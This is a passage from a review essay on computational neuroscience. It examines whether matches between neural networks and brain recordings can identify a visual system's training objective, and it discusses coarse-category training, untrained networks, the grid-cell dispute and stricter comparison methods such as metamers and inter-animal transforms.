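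The final temporal score is uncertain because the paper's text gives 0.96, while a figure caption for what appears to be the same analysis gives 0.84. The revised version still contains both numbers. Either would be a strong correlation, but the recordings came from only four people.

Regions with long half times also tend to mature late in people. Half time correlated at 0.88 with how much a region's surface expands between infancy and adulthood, and at −0.85 with its content of myelin, the insulation around nerve fibres. Raugel and colleagues suggest that the network could serve as a model of how the visual cortex develops. However, these properties all change together from the back of the brain towards the front, so the correlations are not independent evidence.

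The amounts of experience also differ. Two per cent of DINOv3's training is about 800 million images. An infant awake for 600 hours in the first two months, making three glances a second, would have made about 6.5 million glances. O'Doherty and colleagues found categories in the ventral cortex of infants at that age. If infants learn those categories from what they see, they either need far fewer images than DINOv3 or start with something it lacks.

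This developmental analysis covered only DINOv3's own objective, but the researchers also compared trained and untrained versions of seven other networks, including convolutional, label-trained and image-caption ones. The trained versions had similar scores, while the untrained versions varied more. This fits the finding of Gokce and colleagues that training brings different designs closer together.

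### Eight categories instead of a thousand

Mehta and Bonner varied the objective while keeping the network and photographs fixed. They tested whether it was enough to train a network to make far fewer distinctions than ImageNet's 1,000 categories or the image-by-image comparisons of contrastive training require.

They made their coarse labels by passing all the ImageNet pictures through a pretrained network, such as CLIP, and using PCA to find the main directions in which the network's representations varied. With CLIP, the first direction separated natural things from manufactured ones. Splitting the pictures at the median along the first direction gave two categories, and adding splits at the medians of all the pictures along the second and third directions gave four and then eight. The eight CLIP categories each contained between about 94,000 and 221,000 pictures.

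The researchers then trained new networks from random weights to name these categories. The labels were all that the new networks received from CLIP. An eight-way label carries at most 3 bits of information about a picture, compared with about 10 for a 1,000-way label. The networks had a design like AlexNet's, and a comparison network with the same design learned the original 1,000 categories from the same pictures.

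In representational similarity analysis (RSA), networks trained on as few as eight categories matched macaque IT and the human ventral stream at least as well as the 1,000-category network. ResNet-50, ConvNeXt (a newer convolutional design) and a transformer showed a similar pattern in the human data. But the advantage of coarse training depends partly on the measure. With fitted regressions, networks trained on eight categories came close to the 1,000-category network in matching the human ventral stream, and the coarse networks equalled it by 32 categories.

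To test whether the coarse networks had simply learned a cruder version of the 1,000-category representation, Mehta and Bonner reduced both representations to their first few principal components. The coarse network still matched the brain better from three components onwards, so its representation was organised differently.

### People's judgements of similarity

The effect was larger for human behaviour. About 12,000 people had made 4.7 million choices of the odd one out among three pictures, and earlier work had turned these choices into a map of similarities among 1,854 kinds of object. A network trained on eight CLIP-derived categories matched this map better than any of the ready-made networks in the comparison, including CLIP itself and the self-supervised DINO models. It was closer to human judgements than the 1,000-category network for 82% of the objects. Training on coarse categories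 with only 10,000 pictures, about 1% of the set, also matched human judgements better than training on 1,000 categories with all the pictures.

The advantage over the self-supervised networks is less informative than the advantage over the 1,000-category network. The self-supervised networks had their own architectures and training pictures, so this comparison has the same problem as any other ranking of ready-made models. Mehta and Bonner used those networks only as reference points and did not test the differences statistically. A fair test would train a contrastive network with the same architecture on the same pictures.

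The odd-one-out task also favors networks trained to separate broad groups, because people doing it often separate animals from food or vehicles, which is much like what those networks are trained to do. Most contrastive objectives instead push all images apart, even two images of animals.

### Where the coarse labels come from

Training on a small number of categories is not enough by itself to make a network match the brain well. When Mehta and Bonner made the splits from raw pixels instead of a trained network's representations, the categories reflected properties such as brightness and contrast. Networks trained on these categories matched macaque IT and the human ventral stream less well than an untrained network did.

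This control rules out the idea that any division into a few groups would do, but it also draws attention to a weakness in the main result. Three bits is very little information about a picture, but CLIP had learned from a huge number of captioned pictures which three bits were worth having. Some of that knowledge may have reached the new networks through the labels. Mehta and Bonner checked this by taking labels from other sources:

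| Source of the coarse labels | Human ventral stream, against 1,000 categories | Similarity judgements, against 1,000 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Other trained networks (AlexNet, a labelled transformer, DINOv3) | Reached the same level | Better, except with two or four DINOv3 categories |
| Eight categories chosen by hand | About equal | Better |
| WordNet, a dictionary of word meanings arranged as a tree | Better only at 57 categories | Better from 10 categories upwards |

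The handmade categories combined three distinctions: natural or manufactured, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. They did slightly worse than the eight CLIP categories on both tests, so a pretrained network is helpful but not essential. However, the handmade labels are not wholly independent of the brain data, because Mehta and Bonner chose distinctions already known to organise the ventral stream. WordNet is a more neutral check, and matching the cortex with its labels required many more than eight categories.

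DINOv3 learns without labels, so the results with its categories show that the coarse distinctions need not come from people. A brain would still need some source for them before its own visual system was trained. Mehta and Bonner suggest signals from the prefrontal cortex, the amygdala or the thalamus, or an inborn tendency to divide the world in certain ways. The categories at two months are compatible with this, but nobody has shown that such signals train the visual cortex.

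A network can match IT without learning to tell individual images apart. This result is useful for the debate about objectives because the success of contrastive networks had made that ability look important.

### Untrained networks and V1

Some of the match between networks and the visual cortex requires no training objective. Mehta and Bonner's untrained network matched macaque V1 best, and in people's early visual cortex it scored close to all the networks trained on learned or original categories. Several earlier studies found similar results, but recent work has shown that V1 results can be fragile.

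Leutenegger reported in *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) that an untrained network matched V1 better than a trained one when the images were 224 pixels wide. At 32 pixels, the size used in training, the trained network scored 0.046 and the untrained one 0.045, so the advantage came from testing the trained network at a size it had not been trained on.

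Later that year, Leutenegger (2026), in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*, traced the remaining advantage to how researchers prepare the recordings. Some voxels give larger readings than others whatever the picture. If researchers leave this fixed profile in the data, RSA results depend more on how strongly each picture drives V1 as a whole, which varies with the picture's contrast, than on which voxels it drives. Differences in average activity between network units have the same effect, which was larger for the untrained network than for the trained one.

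In one fMRI dataset, the untrained network led by 0.030 with the original method, and removing the profile reduced the lead to 0.005. For a second dataset, with eight people, Leutenegger predicted that leaving the profile in would put the untrained network ahead. The untrained network led by 0.116, and it was ahead in all eight people. With that dataset's standard preparation, none of 28 versions of the analysis favoured the untrained network. With a fitted regression, the trained network led in both datasets.

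These networks are small, and their scores were low. The regressions reached only 10 to 15% of the lower bound of the noise ceiling in the second dataset, and a simple description of each picture's brightness and contrast did better than any of them. The study did not include macaque recordings, so it does not overturn Mehta and Bonner's V1 result. But Mehta and Bonner used the same kind of dissimilarity without centring each network unit across pictures, so their result needs the same check.

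### Untrained networks beyond V1

In higher areas, the role of architecture is more disputed. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of Visual Activity in the Brain* (Truzzi and Cusack, 2020) concluded that AlexNet's architecture contributed more to its similarity with IT than its learned weights did. In the ResNet-50 study, however, random weights predicted face, body and place regions much less accurately than trained weights did.

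In *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo*, Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner (2025) compared dozens of wide networks with random weights to brain recordings from monkeys and people, to find which architectural features help a network match the brain. The successful networks were convolutional, and they shrank the grid of image positions from layer to layer while adding many more channels. ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study* describes their scores as strikingly close to those of classic trained networks. Untrained transformers did far worse, according to the summary in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026).

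Mehta and Bonner describe the result more cautiously, citing it among reports that untrained networks rival trained ones in early visual cortex but fall far behind in higher areas. Since Bonner co-wrote both studies, the more enthusiastic account probably overstates the result for IT.

*Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* describes an evolutionary search for architectures that best matched the brain when their weights were random. With random weights, the selected architectures outscored networks trained to classify images, under both regression and RSA. Because the search used brain data to choose the architectures, it in effect trained their design. Evolution could similarly select a wiring plan whose first random connections already produce useful responses.

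An untrained network has not been optimised for any objective, but its architecture still reflects knowledge of images. Engineers kept convolution and pooling because they work well on photographs, in which an object can appear anywhere and neighbouring points belong together. When a network with random weights matches biological responses, the match therefore shows how much of this knowledge the architecture can hold. In a brain, the corresponding structure would come from evolution.

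### Training on distance, position and rotation

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Vision CNNs Trained to Estimate Spatial Latents Learned Similar Ventral-Stream-Aligned Representations*, tested a very different objective. IT neurons carry information about an object's position and angle, even though textbooks often say that the ventral stream identifies objects and the dorsal stream locates them. The ventral stream might therefore have developed to estimate position and angle rather than identity.

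Ordinary photographs rarely come with exact measurements, so the researchers used a 3D graphics engine to generate up to 100 million images. Each showed one object from 117 categories at a random position and angle against a random background. The training was supervised because the engine provided the correct answers, but the spatial tasks used no category names. All the networks in the main comparison used the same ResNet-50 design and the same images. The scores below are from Brain-Score and show the average match to macaque V1, V2, V4 and IT.

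| What the network learned to report | Brain score |
|---|---|
| Distance of the object | 0.399 |
| Category of the object | 0.412 |
| All the spatial and category answers | 0.411 |
| 1,000 ImageNet categories (real photographs) | 0.430 |

A network trained to output a single number, an object's distance, came within 0.013 of the brain score of a network trained on 117 categories. Networks trained on position or rotation reached comparable scores. During training, the brain score rose as a network got better at its spatial task, just as it rose in other networks as they got better at naming objects. Researchers have often taken the rise with object naming as a sign that the ventral stream evolved for recognition, but by the same reasoning, the rise with spatial tasks would suggest that it evolved to judge distance.

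The spatial networks matched the category networks on average, but the two could still differ in how well they predicted IT. The spatial networks did significantly worse on two of five further sets of IT recordings and better on one. In a recognition test, their errors were also less like those of primates, though such a test favours networks trained to recognise things. Zhuang and colleagues had found that networks trained on single-image tasks, including estimating the distance of each point, predicted V4 well but not IT. The two studies used different pictures, and estimating one object's distance may require a network to find the object first.

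### Why different training gives similar networks

Two networks could reach the same score by matching different parts of the brain's responses, so Xie and colleagues compared the networks directly, using a measure of how similarly two layers represent the same pictures. In the early and middle layers, networks trained to estimate different quantities often differed no more than networks that were trained to estimate the same quantity but started from different random weights. Networks trained on different quantities diverged only in the last layers, and those trained on rotation diverged most.

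One reason is that a network also learns about properties it isn't trained to output. An object's rotation is measured from its usual upright view, so a network has to work out roughly what the object is before it can estimate the rotation. To test this more generally, Xie and colleagues trained networks to estimate distance, position or rotation from pictures of either one category or many. The networks trained on many categories represented category better in their middle layers, although the objective didn't reward this. Varying the pictures thus had some of the effect one might expect from changing the objective.

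Surveys of ready-made networks support the same conclusion. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) looked for dimensions, or patterns of response across pictures, that recur in networks with different designs, tasks and training data. The most widely shared dimensions were the most similar to human fMRI responses. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of them hardly lowered its representational similarity to the brain. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* surveyed 162 networks and reports a correlation of 0.74 between how widely shared a network's dimensions were and how well the network predicted responses in macaque IT.

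The likely explanation is that these dimensions describe the visual world, and many kinds of training on varied pictures lead to them. But training on labels based on raw pixels led away from them, and so did training an autoencoder to rebuild images, judging by the IT scores. An objective can therefore produce the shared dimensions without being the one that the brain uses.

If the brain's objective has a distinctive effect, it is more likely to appear where successful networks differ. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) looks for such differences using people's judgements of how alike two faces look. It compares networks that share one architecture, VGG-16, but differ in their objectives and training images. The networks that best accounted for the judgements were trained either to recover the hidden properties from which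 a face image was generated or to tell natural faces apart. Only one network represented each kind of objective, and the experiment did not pair every objective with every set of training images, so the effects of the two factors are not fully separated.

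## Whether the scores can tell one objective from another

Since very different objectives can produce similar networks, a good match with the brain may be only weak evidence for any one of them. A short calculation with invented numbers shows how weak. Suppose two accounts of IT start out equally likely: under A it learns by a contrastive objective, and under B by predicting features. If A is true, a contrastive network would match IT as well as it does with probability 0.90. If B is true, the same match would still occur with probability 0.85. After the match, the probability of A is

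$$\frac{0.90 \times 0.5}{0.90 \times 0.5 + 0.85 \times 0.5} = 0.51$$

The experiment has raised the probability of A only from 50% to 51%. The change depends on the ratio between the probability of the match under A and its probability under B, so even a very high score can make little difference. If the match had a probability of only 0.10 under B, the same result would have raised the probability of A to 90%. This is why the poor IT scores of autoencoders are informative, while a tie between two contrastive methods is not.

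Ten independent matches, each with a probability of 0.90 under A and 0.85 under B, would raise the probability of A to only 64%, and real studies are not independent, since they reuse the same networks, recordings and scoring methods. One failed match would have been stronger evidence than one successful match. It has a probability of 0.10 under A and 0.15 under B, so it would have lowered the probability of A to 40%. The most useful tests are therefore ones that a good model could easily fail, and many researchers have recently tried to design them.

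### Several winners on one benchmark

Höfling and colleagues measured how often networks' scores tie, using fMRI recordings of ten people watching short videos. Of the 47 networks they tested, the V-JEPA 2 family had the highest overall scores under both representational similarity analysis (RSA) and linear predictivity. But CLIP came close, as did VGG-Transformer, which learned to recover the three-dimensional layout of a scene.

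To define a tie, the researchers randomly drew ten people from their group of ten, allowing repeats, and averaged the top network's scores over them. They repeated this many times and took the range that contained 95% of the averages. Any network whose average fell inside that range counted as "effectively equivalent" to the top network. Most brain regions had several such networks.

This rule probably finds too many ties. The same ten people supplied the scores for every network, so comparing two networks person by person could reveal a small but consistent difference that the rule misses.

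Under linear predictivity, the best networks predicted almost every region at least as well as another person's brain did. The target was substantially higher when Höfling and colleagues reduced the noise by using the average of nine people to predict the tenth. Still, one common version of the benchmark can no longer be used to rank better models. RSA showed no similar sign of saturation.

### A region's relations to other regions

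Höfling and colleagues then added a second requirement, that a layer resembling V1 should also resemble V2, V4 and the other regions to the same degree that V1 does. They compared one person's V1 with each of 19 visual regions in another person, which gave V1 a profile of 19 scores. They did the same for the other regions and for the network layers, then correlated the profiles.

An invented example with four regions shows what this adds:

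| Compared with | Another person's V1 | Layer from network A | Layer from network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| V2 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| V4 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| MT | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.65 |

An ordinary benchmark would give the two layers equal scores as models of V1. But layer A's profile has a correlation of almost 1 with the real V1's profile, while layer B's correlation is −0.65. Layer B contains enough information to predict everything, so its success in predicting V1 is not evidence that it works like V1.

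In the real data, each region's profile was very similar from person to person and different from the profiles of other regions. For six regions, including V1, V2 and V3, the profile also resembled the pattern of physical connections in brain scans of 1,065 other people more than expected by chance.

No network's profiles matched people's as closely as people's matched each other's. V-JEPA 2 did especially badly, and for most regions it was ruled out once networks had to score near the top on both tests. Under linear predictivity, its layers predicted V1 and higher areas about equally well, much like layer B in the example. The network with the best scores can therefore be useful for predicting brain responses but still be a doubtful model of how a region computes them.

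The second test narrows the list of candidates, but it does not show that the training objective caused the failure. V-JEPA 2 is a transformer, so each of its layers can combine information from the whole clip. This could blur the differences between early and late regions whatever the objective. A fair test would compare the profiles of networks that differ only in objective.

The tuning-sensitive measure in *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* is another stricter test. An algorithm splits the responses of a brain region or a network layer into 20 non-negative components. Two images count as linked if both drive the same component most strongly. The researchers run the algorithm 50 times, tabulate how often each pair of images is linked, and correlate the brain's table with the network's.

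In simulations, mixing the axes of a code lowered this score, while the RSA similarity between the mixed and original codes stayed high. But the study's main result was a closer match to the ventral stream than to the other two streams, which again distinguishes brain regions rather than objectives.

### Stimuli that a network treats as the same

Brain benchmarks mostly use natural photographs, films and sounds. Two systems can agree on these and disagree on almost all other stimuli. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) looked for such disagreements by making new stimuli called metamers, which are physically different stimuli that a system cannot tell apart. For example, yellow light and a suitable mixture of red and green light look the same to people.

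To make a metamer for a network, the researchers started with a natural image or sound $x$ and recorded the activity $f(x)$ that it evoked in one layer. They then took random noise $x'$ and changed it step by step to reduce

$$\| f(x') - f(x) \|^2$$

This is like training, except that the weights stay fixed and the input changes. The process ends when the altered noise evokes nearly the same activity as the original. If the original was a dog, the network also classifies the new image as a dog, because the later layers receive almost the same input.

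If the network ignores the same things people do, people should also see a dog. People often recognised the metamers for early layers, but those for late layers of many networks looked or sounded like noise, and people could not recognise them. This happened with vision and hearing networks, and with self-supervised networks as well as those trained on labels.

Other networks also tended to fail on the metamers that people could not recognise. Each network had therefore learned to ignore some things that people and other networks do not. Changes to training or architecture made the metamers easier for people to recognise, but did not close the gap between people and networks.

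How well people recognised a network's metamers was also largely unrelated to its score on standard brain benchmarks. A network can predict cortical responses to photographs yet respond identically to two images that no person would confuse. This is a serious problem for any claim that such a network sees as people do, but it does little to help choose between labelled and unlabelled training, because networks trained either way had it.

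### Grid cells and the choice of target

The clearest dispute over inferring an objective concerns grid cells, which lie in the medial entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus. These are navigation cells, so the dispute is relevant here for its reasoning and is not evidence about vision or hearing. As an animal explores a room, each grid cell fires at many places, which form a regular hexagonal lattice. The cells belong to a few groups called modules. Cells in one module have the same lattice, shifted by different amounts.

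Many researchers think that grid cells support path integration, which is tracking one's position by adding up one's movements. Starting in 2018, several groups trained recurrent networks to do this and reported units that looked like grid cells. These results seemed to show that brains have grid cells because they need to path-integrate.

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) tested this in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* by training more than 11,000 networks. Each network received a starting position and a series of velocities in a simulated square room 2.2 metres wide, and had to output its current position. The researchers varied the architecture, the training method and, most importantly, the form of the position output.

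Most networks learned the task, with errors below 10 centimetres. Few of them had grid cells, even though a single unit with a sufficiently grid-like pattern was enough to count. Whether grids appeared depended on the target that the programmer had chosen for the output:

| Target for the output | Grid-like units |
|---|---|
| Coordinates (Cartesian or polar) | None |
| Place cells with a single bump of activity | None |
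| A narrow bump minus a wider one | Rarely |
| The same, with each bump scaled by a softmax function | Yes, at suitable widths |

Place cells are hippocampal neurons that fire at one or a few places in a room. Modellers often represent a place cell's activity as a bump that fades with distance from the cell's preferred place. The targets that produced grids also had a surrounding ring where activity fell below zero.

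A simplified calculation shows why the ring matters. Suppose the two bumps have widths $\sigma$ and $2\sigma$ and the same total size, which is roughly what the softmax scaling achieves. The strength with which the target contains a wave of spatial frequency $k$ is then

$$e^{-\sigma^2k^2/2} - e^{-2\sigma^2k^2}$$

This is zero at $k = 0$, because the two bumps cancel, and close to zero for very fine waves. In between, it peaks at about $k = 0.96/\sigma$. With a width of 12 centimetres, which worked well in the simulations, the favoured wave repeats every 78 centimetres. A single bump peaks at $k = 0$, so it favours no repeating pattern.

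The target therefore already contains a preferred spacing, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that widening the bumps widened the grids. The networks also produced only one module at a time, unlike the brain. Real place cells do not have the ring, and their fields vary in size and number. When the researchers varied the target cells' fields in the same way, the networks tracked position just as accurately but developed no grid cells.

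### The reply and what survived it

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) defend the trained networks in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*. In all three architectures they tested, broad place cells without a ring gave square grids, adding the ring gave irregular patterns, and also preventing negative activity gave hexagonal grids. They explain these results by the frequencies present in the target. A hexagonal pattern is a sum of three waves at 60 degrees to one another, and preventing negative activity favours that combination.

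One of the three networks did no path integration. It only converted one description of position into another, yet it still developed hexagonal grids. The theory explains the hexagons well, but it also shows that path integration is not needed to produce them.

In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) describe how Sorscher's group replied to their criticism. Sorscher's group treated it as an accusation of undisclosed fine-tuning and argued that the theory already accounted for the networks without grids. They also reported that grids were stable across different target widths, and that targets without a ring could produce lattices under the right settings.

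Schaeffer and colleagues answered that the stability test covered only widths from 11 to 13 centimetres, and that grids often disappeared between 8 and 20 centimetres. The lattices from targets without a ring were square and came from a more complicated network, which randomly switched off half the units in one layer during training. The lattices vanished without that step, but the network still tracked position well.

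Despite the tone of the dispute, both sides accept that the shape of the target is essential. The first-page summary of the paper by Sorscher and colleagues lists it, although the adjacent highlights mention only path integration and nonnegative firing. The critics are right that these networks do not show that path integration produces grid cells by itself, but that does not mean path integration is irrelevant.

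Dorrell and Whittington (2026) review the literature in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* and find a role for path integration. Models that only encode position efficiently can produce hexagonal lattices, but the lattices of different cells point in different directions, often 30 degrees apart, while in a real module they all line up. Adding path integration to the models lines them up because, if every cell in a module has the same lattice, a step north always moves activity from one particular cell to another, wherever the animal is. With unrelated patterns, the circuit would have to learn a separate rule for every place.

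Their own simulations show how the best code depends on several requirements together. They assume fewer neurons than positions and no negative activity:

| | Position must be easy to read with a weighted sum | Nonlinear reading allowed |
|---|---|---|
| No path integration | Place cells with one field | Place cells with several scattered fields |
| Path integration | One grid module | Several grid modules |

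With plenty of neurons, ordinary place cells are best in all four cases. The explanation therefore combines path integration with a limited number of neurons and a demanding measure of how well the code represents position. Dorrell and Whittington consider the question largely settled, though only two models derive several modules, and one of them is theirs.

They also rely on evidence that did not come from matching. Removing a type of receptor from the mouse entorhinal region disrupted grid cells, left other spatial cells intact and impaired path integration. Sorscher and colleagues were more cautious about such experiments, because it is hard to separate grid cells cleanly from their neighbours. Some trained networks also still differ in mechanism from the leading circuit models of the brain, in which grid cells perform path integration. These networks can path-integrate without their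 grid cells, using units with striped firing patterns.

In *The Principle of Isomorphism*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) suggest that a task constrains population activity more than single-cell activity. The activity of a module of grid cells repeats in two directions, so its possible states form a doughnut-shaped surface. They derive this shape from the requirements of navigation. When they built the shape into a network, hexagonal firing appeared only for doughnuts of intermediate size. Smaller ones gave blurred patterns and larger ones gave squares, so something besides the task must produce the hexagonal pattern.

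The same caution applies to sensory networks. The grid-cell researchers knew what neurons they hoped to find when they chose their targets, whereas engineers mostly designed SimCLR and similar methods to recognise objects, not to reproduce IT. That makes these methods' match to IT less suspicious. But their cropping and recolouring are also choices that shape the result, and crediting only "contrastive learning" could hide that.

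### High prediction scores without the right cells

An earlier study had reported that, as measured by linear predictivity, navigation networks predicted recordings from mouse entorhinal cortex nearly as well as recordings from other mice did. Schaeffer and colleagues asked how this could be true of networks with few grid cells and only one module.

They suspected that the better networks simply had richer activity. A regression can build a closer fit from many independent patterns than from a few. A standard measure of this richness is the participation ratio,

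$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the activity along its $i$-th principal component. Four components with equal variance give a ratio of 4. If one has a variance of 3.7 and the others 0.1 each, the ratio is about 1.2, because nearly all the variation lies along one direction.

Networks with higher participation ratios had higher published scores. Other groups found the same relationship in macaque IT and in human auditory cortex. Schaeffer and colleagues warn that the correlation is not strong evidence yet, since a better model might also need richer activity. But whenever one objective scores slightly above another, a difference in participation ratio is a possible mundane explanation, which a study could check by reporting the ratio for both networks.

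### The general objection

In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) extend the criticism to most comparisons between networks and human vision. They object that benchmarks measure how well a network predicts without testing why its predictions succeed. Tigers in ordinary photographs have both the shape and the stripes of a tiger, so a network that responds to stripes could predict the activity of a brain region that responds to shape. More ordinary photographs would not expose the difference, but an experiment that put the stripes on a teapot could.

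Psychologists have run many experiments that change one property and hold the others fixed. Bowers and colleagues argue that deep networks explain almost none of the results, and that a model of human vision should explain them. This is a strong objection to treating a benchmark score as proof of a shared mechanism. It applies less to studies that manipulate something, such as the experiments that swapped objects in front of monkeys.

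The critics can also mistake a real feature of the brain for a flaw in the model. Malhotra and Bowers later claimed that networks predict IT largely by processing the backgrounds of pictures. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) reply in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* that IT itself represents much besides an object's category, so a good model of IT should respond to backgrounds too. To settle such a point, researchers need to know what both the neurons and the network do.

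Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) tested the scoring methods in *System Identification of Neural Systems*. They replaced the brain with an artificial network whose design they knew, then checked whether the usual scores would identify that design among several candidates. The results varied a good deal with factors such as the choice of images. High scores did not reliably indicate broader features of the architecture either.

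Han and colleagues tested the scores under ideal conditions, since an artificial network can supply as much clean data as needed. If the scores can fail under those conditions, they can also fail with a brain. The study was trying to identify architectures, but the same method could test whether the scores can identify an objective. Researchers could train several networks of the same design on the same images with different objectives, treat one network as the brain, and check whether the scores pick out its objective.

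### Treating a model as one more animal

Feather and colleagues have responded by proposing a clearer standard for success, the NeuroAI Turing Test, which requires a model to be as similar to a brain as one brain is to another. Researchers choose a measure of difference and apply it to every pair of animals, then to the model and each animal. They compare the two sets of results with a statistical test. The model passes if the two sets do not differ significantly and the model is not systematically further from the animals than they are from one another. A model of a whole organism must also pass a similar test of behaviour.

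By this standard, models have little room left to improve on some familiar benchmarks. The best models reach about 90% of the similarity between animals on a common set of macaque IT recordings, as they did in mouse visual cortex, and do about as well on some human fMRI data. Models still fall clearly short elsewhere, including in a frontal area of the monkey brain and in human auditory cortex when scored by RSA. Feather and colleagues conclude that the field needs harder datasets more than small gains on the old ones.

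The comparison with other animals is useful, but passing it is easier than it sounds. Many recordings come from only a few animals, and a statistical test with so little data often finds no difference even when one exists. Whether a model passes also depends on the measure. Höfling and colleagues found that networks met the standard under linear predictivity but not under RSA. Two models with different objectives can also both pass.

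Regression may be too flexible for comparing models with brains, and matching units one to one may be too strict. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) allow a model exactly as much flexibility as is needed to translate one animal's responses into another's. They define the inter-animal transform class as the strictest set of mappings that predicts one animal's responses from another's as accurately as possible.

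They also require the mapping to work in both directions. Ordinary regression predicts the brain from the model, so it does not penalize a model for having features that the brain lacks. Predicting the model from the brain exposes those features. This could matter when comparing objectives, because a model trained on one objective might learn everything that IT represents and also much that IT does not.

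To develop the method, Thobani and colleagues used neural networks as simulated animals. Each was an AlexNet trained on small images with a contrastive objective, the design that had matched the mouse well. The networks differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training images. Even so, linear regression predicted the middle layers of one network from those of another only moderately well.

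The cause was the non-linear function at the end of each layer. Before that function was applied, the activities of two animals were almost linearly related. The function, $\log(1 + e^x)$, squashes negative values towards zero. Suppose one unit receives inputs of −2, 0 and 2 while its counterpart in another animal receives 2, 0 and −2. The inputs lie on a straight line when plotted against each other. The first unit outputs 0.13, 0.69 and 2.13, and the second outputs the same values in reverse order, so the plotted outputs lie on a curve.

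Thobani and colleagues therefore undo the function, fit a linear mapping and apply the function again. They call this the zippering transform because the animals' activities diverge after each non-linear step and align again before the next. The transform was better than plain regression at predicting matching layers and at telling different layers apart. Matching single units, the strictest measure, did worse at both. A much more flexible seven-layer network did not predict matching layers substantially better than the transform.

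Nobody knows the exact function for real neurons, so researchers have to approximate it. Thobani and colleagues report that mappings of this kind predicted responses accurately in mouse electrode recordings and human fMRI, and still separated brain areas. The results also supported networks with a simulated cortical sheet as models of the visual system.

This weakens the argument that a measure must give up accuracy to become more specific. But the simulated animals all had the same objective, so the method's success shows that it can recognise a layer, which is easier than recognising an objective. Adding simulated animals trained on labels, prediction or coarse categories would show whether the method can also tell objectives apart.
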